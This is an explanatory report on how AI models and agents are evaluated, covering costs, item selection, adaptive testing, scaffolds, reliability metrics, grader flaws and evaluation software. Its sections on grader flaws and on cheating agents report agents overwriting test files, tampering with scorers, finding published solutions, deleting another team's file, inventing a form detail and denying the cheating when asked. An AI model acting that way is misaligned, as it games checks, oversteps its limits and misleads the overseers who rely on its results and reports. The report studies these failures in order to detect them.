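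Three judge models then grade every summary, each using 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists median prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens for comparable models. At those prices, each verdict costs 0.7 cents, and the 9,000 verdicts cost $63. Evaluating one model costs $219 in total, and evaluating ten would cost about $2,200 at the same prices. With one prompt, one answer and one judge, the hospital would pay $12 per model.

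Testing AI agents, which work through many steps, costs far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by 9 models on 9 benchmarks, or about $1.84 per attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running all of these attempts eight times would cost $320,000.

Limiting an agent's compute makes evaluation cheaper, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes the measured capability. A test with a low limit shows what the agent can do with little compute, which may be well below what a determined user could get from it.

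### Which items are worth running

Many items provide almost no information about a particular model. In the one-parameter formula, an item's information is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model passes it. An item that the model passes half the time contributes 0.25, about thirteen times the 0.0196 from an item it passes 98 percent of the time. The two-parameter formula is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination, so doubling a quadruples the information when P is the same.

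Evaluators can shrink a benchmark by selecting its questions carefully. An early example, tinyBenchmarks from 2024, reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 percent, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Most of this 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less precise score. A random sample of 100 questions would typically miss the full score by 3 to 4 points, and bringing the typical error down to 2 points would take about 250 to 400 random questions. Careful selection therefore reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of about three or four.

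The advantage was smaller in a recent test on agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) selected 32 of the 295 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and used them to predict nine models' scores on the full benchmark. It left each model out of the selection in turn and tested the prediction on that model.

| How the 32 tasks were chosen | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.95 |
| At random within levels of difficulty | 5.08 |
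| By a method inspired by item response theory | 8.08 |
| By the best method tested | 4.42 |

About 53 randomly chosen tasks should give the same error as 32 chosen by the best method. The method inspired by item response theory did worse than chance, perhaps because eight models provide too little data to estimate the properties of 295 tasks. A larger subset of 50 tasks cut the recorded running time by a factor of 6.6 and preserved 91.7 percent of the verdicts on whether one model beat another when both score and speed counted. An error of 4 or 5 points is acceptable for discarding weak candidates, but not for choosing between two models that are 2 points apart.

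A simpler method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. Each of these tasks provides at least 84 percent of the maximum possible information about an average earlier agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that this filter shrinks agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking. An agent's score on the subset does not estimate its score on the whole benchmark unless the evaluator corrects for the missing easy and hard tasks.

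Evaluators can also shorten each attempt. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of an agent's attempt whether it will succeed, and stops the attempt once the outcome seems clear. This saved many steps on three benchmarks and largely preserved the agents' scores and ranking.

### Adaptive testing

A fixed subset cannot suit every model, because an item that is hard for a weak model may be trivial for a strong one. Adaptive testing chooses items separately for each model from a bank of items whose difficulties are already known. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a cycle of four steps: choose the most informative item, run it, update the estimate of the model's ability, and check whether to stop.

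Suppose the software starts with an ability estimate of 0 and treats abilities as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It gives the model an item of difficulty 0, and the model answers correctly. The estimate rises to about 0.4, so the software next chooses an item of difficulty 0.4. The model gets this item wrong, and the estimate falls to about 0.1. Each further answer moves the estimate less, because the estimate already rests on more evidence.

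The usual rule, which *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) follows, is to stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 0.3, the information must add up to 1/0.3², or 11.1. That takes 45 items that the model has a 50 percent chance of passing, or 567 items that it has a 98 percent chance of passing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also sets a minimum and a maximum number of items. Without the maximum, a model too strong for every item in the bank could be given all of them, because no remaining item is informative.

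A threshold of 0.3 is coarse. It corresponds to a standard error of about 7.5 points on items of medium difficulty. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 takes 400 well-matched items, so adaptive testing still needs many items to separate models that are nearly equal.

The rule for when to stop an evaluation should depend on how precise the estimate is, not on which model is ahead. If an evaluator checks the results after every ten items and stops as soon as one model has a significant lead, chance will produce false winners much more often than the nominal 5 percent of the time.

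*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites work in which adaptive selection reduced the number of items by up to 90 percent, but warns that new benchmarks may have no calibrated item bank. It adds that safety tests may need complete coverage. For example, if nearly every model mentions a patient's allergy, the item that checks for it is of little use for measuring general ability, but a hospital still needs to know whether a model omits it.

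### Old models, new models and different tests

A subset chosen using old models may not measure newer, better models well. Suppose the selected items are those that half of last year's models passed. If this year's models pass them 98 percent of the time, the items hardly distinguish the new models, and the harder items that would were left out. The relationships between items can also change. Old models that failed a dosage item might also have failed most arithmetic items, so one dosage item could stand in for all of them. That may not hold for a new model that uses a calculator.

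*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) studied a similar problem with whole benchmarks, using older models' scores to choose which benchmarks to run on newer ones. In one collection, HELM Lite, every selection method predicted scores less accurately for the new models than for a random group of models, after adjustment for any difference in average score between old and new models. The share of variation explained by one method was 0.31 lower for the new models, a gap that appeared only after the adjustment. Occasionally running the full test on a few new models would reveal such a failure.

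Small subsets of a benchmark seem to remain more reliable when the questions are new than when the models are from a new generation. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) chose small subsets from entire benchmarks and found that they compared models almost as well on unseen questions as on the questions they were chosen from.

The data for choosing a subset also costs money. *Scales++* (2025) gives the total number of calls as

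calls = k × m + ℓ × N

where k is the size of the subset, m the number of models to test, N the size of the full benchmark and ℓ the number of calls per item needed to choose the subset. If an evaluator runs 50 old models on all 14,000 MMLU questions to find the best 100, the preparation takes 700,000 calls. The subset then saves money only from the 51st new model onwards. It pays off much sooner if someone has already published the old models' answers. Qu and colleagues made it faster to compute item difficulties from such answers, but their method still needs the answers.

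Adaptive tests also make models harder to compare, because each model may receive different items, as *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) notes. Evaluators can no longer subtract two models' scores item by item, so they lose most of the precision of a paired comparison. They can't compare percentages of correct answers either, because the software tries to give every model items that it will pass about half the time. The comparison therefore depends entirely on the estimated item difficulties, and errors in those estimates can favour one model.

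To repeat an adaptive test, a second team needs the item bank, the difficulty estimates, the selection rule, the stopping rule and the order of the items. Even then, one different answer early on can change which items follow. Publishing the bank lets others repeat the test but also lets developers train on the items. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that even a private bank can leak if evaluators use too many of its items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* picks at random from the five most informative items instead of always taking the top one, which should spread exposure across more items. For a public comparison of a few models, giving them all the same fixed subset is usually worth the extra items.

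### New items or repeated answers?

Two studies seem to give opposite advice about how to spend a fixed budget. Messing found that repeated answers were a poor use of money on MMLU, where most of the variance came from differences between questions. Asking each question three times left money for only a third as many questions and produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a small pilot. Under that plan, the budget went to new questions first, then to additional prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

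Wang recommends generating several answers to each task and averaging their scores. For two training methods compared on SWE-bench Verified, Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task would cut the standard error of the difference between their scores to about a quarter of its size. *EarlyEval* estimates that running the benchmark once costs several hundred dollars, so 36 runs would cost well over $10,000 per model.

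The results are consistent because Messing estimates one model's average score, while Wang estimates the difference between two models. A model's average depends on how hard the test items happen to be, and repeating the same items doesn't change that. Comparing two similar models on the same items cancels most of this effect. The remaining noise comes mainly from randomness in the models' answers, which repetition reduces.

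In an invented example, each model's data noise has a variance of 0.12 and its prediction noise has a variance of 0.03. For the difference between two versions of the same model, the data noise variance falls to 0.01, while the two prediction noise variances add up to 0.06.

| Plan for each model | Answers per model | Standard error of one score, points | Standard error of the difference, points |
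|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one answer each | 200 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 200 items, three answers each | 600 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 600 items, one answer each | 600 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

If the benchmark has only 200 items, collecting three answers per item instead of one reduces the error of the difference between two scores by about a third but hardly improves the estimate of a single score. If 400 more items are available at no extra cost, using them instead reduces the error more in both cases, though only slightly more for the difference.

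New items are rarely free, however. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best number of answers per item:

K = √( (prediction noise / data noise) × (cost of a new item / cost of one more answer) )

Suppose a new discharge note with its list of key facts costs $5 to prepare and an answer costs 5 cents. To estimate one model's score, the hospital should take √(0.25 × 100) = 5 answers per note. Comparing the two versions costs 10 cents per repetition because both must answer, and the best number of repetitions per note is √(6 × 50), or about 17.

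Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a similar pattern in its combined index, where each model answers 3,000 knowledge questions once but attempts 40 difficult physics questions five times.

The same calculation should include prompts and judges. In Messing's MMLU test, the prompt-related terms together explained only 2.7 percent of the variance, so extra wordings were a low priority. But that figure excludes a prompt that did not ask for a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. Including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70 percent. Evaluators should therefore check a pilot for unreadable answers before using it to divide the budget. When judge models do the scoring, it may be better to spend on extra judges than on extra items, as it was on AILuminate.

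### Items written by models

A language model can also write the test items. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 invented discharge notes of 2,000 tokens each, including the key facts, would cost about $80 in output tokens. A doctor would need 100 hours to check them at six minutes each.

The doctor could check a random sample instead. If 4 of 100 notes have a wrong list of facts, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 2 and 10 percent, which is too high for a comparison decided by a 2-point gap. A second model could also list the facts from each note, without access to the first model's list. The doctor would then read every note where the lists differ and some where they agree, because both models may omit the same drug interaction.

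Correct items can still be repetitive. If the 1,000 notes are ten variations on each of 100 cases, and scores within a case are as strongly correlated as Qiu found for mathematics templates, the notes carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Invented notes may also lack the abbreviations, contradictions and missing pages of real ones. The hospital can check for this by running several models on a small set of real notes and comparing their scores and ranking with those from the invented notes.

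The choice of writer can favour some models over others. A model may process its own wording more easily, which would raise its score. If the hospital keeps only notes that the writer summarizes badly, the test selects for that model's weaknesses and lowers its score. The hospital could expose either problem by using two writers from different companies and comparing the rankings on their items.

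### What remains expensive

Software can run the items, collect the outputs, apply the scorer and calculate the intervals at little cost. If the hospital saves the outputs, it can try a new set of judges for $63 without paying for the summaries again. But someone still has to decide what makes a summary good, and software can't determine whether the items cover that. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that would produce precise but incomplete results because it leaves out coded hate speech.

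A cheaper test may measure less. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the full version at about $9,500 per evaluation. A version that grades the code without running it costs about $4,200, but it cannot show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

Later runs can reuse most of the work of defining quality, but the scorer has to be checked again each time. The hospital needs new human labels for each model, and a doctor takes 20 hours to produce 200 of them. If an hour costs $100, the labels cost $2,000 per model, about nine times the $219 for generating and grading all the summaries.

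The judge can reduce this work but not eliminate it. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, adding the judge's verdicts to 200 human labels narrowed the interval by about a fifth. The hospital could therefore use the judge to get the precision of 200 labels from about 130, saving the doctor seven hours per model.

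## What changes when the output is a long series of actions?

Suppose the hospital wants a model to arrange the follow-up appointment as well as summarize the discharge note. The model has to find the patient's record, search the booking system, choose a date, make the booking and send a letter. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out steps like these. Its output includes changes to the booking system as well as text, and two agents can make the same booking through very different series of actions.

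### What the score describes

A scaffold is the software that lets a model act in this way. It puts the task and a list of tools into the prompt, and the model outputs an action, such as a search for free cardiology appointments in June. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

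The scaffold's developers decide how often to retry a failed search and what to delete when the text becomes too long. If the scaffold deletes a note that the patient cannot come on Fridays, the agent may book a Friday even though the model read the note correctly earlier. A success rate of 70 percent therefore describes a model with a particular scaffold, set of tools, booking system and limits. For Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands, Epoch AI reports results for each combination of model and scaffold.

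### How much the scaffold matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model scored differently with different scaffolds. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15.

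*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a similar pattern across the SWE-bench leaderboard. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 15.6 points. When teams submitted the same model and scaffold again later, the median gap was 5.4 points, though there were only five such cases. Differences in how much effort teams put into their entries may explain some of the 15.6-point gap.

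Two studies tried to separate the contributions of the model and the scaffold, and their figures look contradictory. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed coding agents with item response theory. When it included only models with results from more than one scaffold, and scaffolds with results from more than one model, the choice of model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14 percent and the pairing of the two for 5 percent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7 percent of the variation and the scaffold 0.3 percent.

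The percentages differ because they are shares of different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* divided all the variation in individual successes and failures, most of which comes from the tasks and from chance, while *Model or Scaffold?* considered only differences in ability. The model mattered about nine times as much as the scaffold in one study and six times as much in the other. Even a share of 0.3 percent can matter in practice. If half of all attempts succeed, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds, which is as large as many gaps on leaderboards.

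The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three scaffolds.

No scaffold is best for every model. *Model or Scaffold?* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o solved only 26 percent of tasks with that scaffold, compared with 38 to 39 percent with two others. A comparison that uses one scaffold for all models can therefore favour some of them.

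*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely scaffolds agreed when ranking the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.58) on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web. The paper recommends using several scaffolds when comparing the models themselves. A hospital buying a finished agent should test it with the scaffold it comes with.

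Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of a scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40 to 67 percent, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing anything, its score rose from 73 to 87 percent, a difference of two tasks.

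### Computing power as part of the test

An agent that writes software also compiles and runs it on the test machine. If the machine runs out of memory, the attempt may fail whatever the model did. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and least computing resources. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the experiment, explains that giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before.

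Terminal-Bench's developers followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity, then chose limits that did not affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors. Choosing a limit is still partly a decision about what to measure, since an agent that needs a lot of memory to solve a task will pass under a high limit and fail under a low one.

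### Once in five tries, or five times out of five

If an agent has a chance p of completing a task, and its attempts are independent, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time (pass^k) = p^k

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, the chance of at least one success is 99.97 percent and the chance of five successes is 33 percent. A developer could honestly report either number for the same agent.

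These formulas apply to a single task, so an evaluator cannot plug an agent's average score into them. Suppose agent A always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the other 20, while agent B has an 80 percent chance of completing each task.

| | Average success | At least once in five tries | All five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

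The evaluator can tell these agents apart by running every task five times, then counting how many tasks each agent solves at least once and how many it solves all five times.

Success at least once is the right measure when something can pick out the successful attempt. A program that checks mathematical proofs can discard four wrong proofs and keep a correct fifth. The same measure is right for some risks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to break into a system only once. If the hospital's agent books appointments without supervision, nobody discards the wrong bookings, so success every time matters more.

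Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that predictable failures are easier to manage. The hospital could send the 20 tasks that agent A fails to a clerk, but it can't predict which of agent B's attempts will fail. The comment adds that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to work alone.

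### When variation is error

When the goal is to find which of two models is better on average, variation between runs is error. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. A new method that appears to add 2 or 3 points may therefore add nothing. Averaging several runs reduces this error.

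For someone who has to rely on the agent, the same variation is worth measuring. Averaging would hide the difference between agents A and B. The evaluator still needs repeated runs, but uses them to estimate how much the results vary. That estimate has its own error, which shrinks with more tasks and runs.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It uses "reliability" more broadly than psychologists do, to cover whether an agent behaves dependably, and divides it into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

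| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether time and cost stay the same |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
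| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80 percent stated confidence succeed 80 percent of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
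| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur |

An agent can be well calibrated but have poor discrimination. If it reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which attempts failed.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1, and agent B would score (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

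They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA, with 165 tasks, involves browsing the web and handling files. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

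Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse with reworded instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

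Some of the lack of progress comes from how the metrics work. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so they had little room to improve. Outcome consistency can fall as an agent gets better. An agent that always fails a task has an outcome consistency of 1 on that task, and if a later version succeeds half the time, the score drops to 0. Two of the consistency metrics also penalize an agent for reaching the right result by different routes, a variation that matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer.

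The results for outcome consistency and rewording are harder to dismiss, because users would notice both problems. But these results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that other scaffolds could give different results. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

### Graders that accept wrong work or reject right work

A program usually grades an agent by inspecting the result, for example by checking the booking system or running tests on the new code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions for trusting the grade. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt only if the agent completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

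They examined ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and none met all the reporting criteria. The table shows how much some of the flaws could distort scores.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible tasks by doing nothing | 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
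| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, so the checks stopped working | 28 points too low |

In some τ-bench tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the grader checked only for that. This flaw let an agent that returned empty responses pass 38 percent of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o passed.

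On OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks (28 percent) were broken, so the broken checks could have lowered any agent's Chrome score by at most 28 points.

Evaluators can catch many of these faults before testing any model. An agent that does nothing should score close to zero, and a program that carries out a known correct solution should pass every task.

More recent benchmarks have similar problems. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested. A faulty grader may therefore undermine claims about how much agents can do more than claims about which agent is best.

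### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

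| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the top models is uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. The rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may cheat more or less often on other work. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

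Cheating can account for much of a benchmark score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the success rate to 26.1 percent. The strictest warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

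### Why someone has to read the whole record

Evaluators find this cheating in the full record of a run, which contains every prompt, reply, action and tool result, because a list of passes and failures doesn't show it. The record can also show that something other than the model caused a failure. In 13 runs of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the grader crashed because the scaffold had given the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.

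Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a UK AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

These records are too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use a language model to search them. UK AISI refined its monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had found. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its own tool found, and also warns that the tool can miss cases. Confirming flagged runs removes false alarms, but people also have to read some unflagged runs to find the missed cases.

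### Following a few long tasks closely

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) take close reading further. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live websites and people. The evaluators may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge it mainly by studying the record of its actions.

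For their own experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with a scaffold called OpenClaw, took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had decided.

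People intervened five times. Four interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable because the agent already had the login details but had lost track of them. The record also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for one. The researchers had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help, which they acknowledge may have encouraged it to make up the number. A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a complete success.

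Such an experiment can show that something is possible before a benchmark for it exists. It also tests parts of the work that benchmarks usually leave out, such as dealing with another company's approval process. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because app stores may soon have to handle large numbers of apps submitted by agents.

The drawback of this realism is that one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. With the simple Bayesian method for small benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for the success rate after one success in one attempt is 16 to 99 percent. A single run also cannot show which of two agents is better. Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

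Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would show, recording every intervention and reporting the cost. They also published the full record of their run, so other researchers can check their account. Nobody can repeat the run exactly, because websites and Apple's review process change. A later agent might also find a description of the experiment online, which would make the task easier.

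## What does evaluation software do, and what does it leave undone?

An evaluation harness can send the hospital's discharge notes to a model, collect the answers and average the scores, so the hospital doesn't need to write its own program. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using a harness because home-made code introduces errors and makes results harder for others to repeat. Its examples are Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Such software is good at recording what happened during a test, but it gives much less help in deciding whether the test was the right one.

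### One small test in Inspect

A test in Inspect consists mainly of a dataset of items, a solver that produces an answer to each one, and a scorer that marks the answers. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a model can find the dose of apixaban in a discharge note. Each item has an ID, a note with a question about the dose, and a target such as "2.5 mg". The solver can be a single call to the model or an agent that works through many steps. The scorer in this example checks whether the target appears anywhere in the answer.

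Inspect calls each pass through the dataset an epoch. With four notes and three epochs, the results might be:

| Note | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Inspect first averages the epochs for each note, then averages the notes, which gives an accuracy of 0.67. The standard error is the standard deviation of the four note averages divided by the square root of 4, or 0.24. Treating the twelve answers as independent would wrongly give 0.14.

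Inspect then writes a log with the prompts, answers, scores and settings, so the hospital can rescore the answers if it later finds a fault in the scorer.

This scorer would pass an answer of "12.5 mg", five times the right dose, because it contains the characters "2.5 mg". Four notes are too few for an interval based on the standard error, so the hospital needs one of the methods for small benchmarks. Inspect would run this test and report its results without warning about either problem.

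Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the rules for a shared collection of Inspect tests, covers many such details. Contributors should fix each dataset to an exact version, so that later edits by its owner do not silently change the test. They should give every item a permanent ID, and let the program crash when something unexpected happens instead of carrying on with bad data. They should also include a "gold" solver, which gives the known correct answers, to check that the scorer passes them. The gold solver would not reveal the problem with "12.5 mg", since it never gives a wrong answer, so the hospital would also need to test the scorer on some wrong answers that look almost right.

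Some faults appear only when the evaluator runs the items more than once. Suppose the hospital stores the size of each dosing error in the score's metadata and writes its own formula to average these sizes. Inspect Evals warns that such a formula will give wrong results with more than one epoch, or pass through the items, because Inspect combines the main scores across epochs but not the metadata.

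### Checking a judge within the software

For tests that use a judge model, Inspect Evals offers an optional tool that compares the judge's scores with 50 to 100 trusted labels. It uses isotonic calibration, which converts each judge score into an expected human score and ensures that a higher judge score never produces a lower expected human score.

For example, doctors might pass 30 percent of the summaries that a judge rates 6, 50 percent of those rated 7, 40 percent of those rated 8 and 90 percent of those rated 9. The figures for 7 and 8 are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, which is 45 percent if the two groups are the same size. If the judge rates half of a model's summaries 7 and half 9, the estimated pass rate is (45 + 90) / 2 = 67.5 percent.

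The tool adds the uncertainty in this conversion to the ordinary sampling error. If the resulting intervals are too wide to separate two systems, the evaluator has to collect more labels. The evaluator also has to decide whose labels to trust. Inspect Evals allows a stronger judge model to supply them, but the result then estimates the stronger model's judgments rather than doctors' judgments. Because a judge's errors can differ between models, a conversion learned from one model's summaries may be wrong for another's.

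### How the other tools differ

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness is best known for testing open models on standard benchmarks. Its tasks are mostly short configuration files, each with a version number that the harness prints beside the score. The version number matters because a different scoring rule can change the result, as the dispute over LLaMA's MMLU scores showed.

Stanford designed HELM to compare many models on many tasks under the same conditions. It reports measures besides accuracy, such as calibration and robustness, and its public leaderboards let readers read individual prompts and answers. Inspect is more flexible for testing agents, since its solvers can use tools and run code in an isolated environment.

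Product teams usually test a whole application, including its prompts, document search and user interface. Commercial tools such as LangSmith record the steps an application takes for each request, and a team can save failures as test cases and rerun them after every change. Many teams use something simpler. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed one designer who compared prompts for a creative-writing assistant in a very large spreadsheet, reading the characters' lines aloud and marking each out of ten. In another team, an intern built a platform where interior designers scored the product's accuracy.

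The table compares the three open frameworks with evalci, a statistics library. "By hand" means the evaluator can add the feature using the framework's records.

| | Inspect, with Inspect Evals | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | evalci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned tasks | Built in | Built in | Built in for leaderboard releases | Absent |
| Item-level records | Built in | Built in, as an option | Built in | Needs them as input |
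| Clustered errors | Built in, as an option | By hand | By hand | Built in |
| Paired errors | By hand | By hand | By hand | Built in |
| Validation of judge models | Optional tool | By hand | By hand | Absent |
| Stated construct | By hand | By hand | By hand | Absent |

A spreadsheet can hold item-level records, but a team that uses one has to do everything else in the table by hand.

### A library for the missing statistics

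evalci, which Chandrahas released in 2026, takes a table with one row per answer, listing the item, the model and the score. It reads the output of lm-evaluation-harness and HELM directly, and Inspect users can export their results to a plain table. One command then produces a sentence such as "Model A beats Model B" with the gap, its confidence interval, the number of items and a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large if the two models were equally good.

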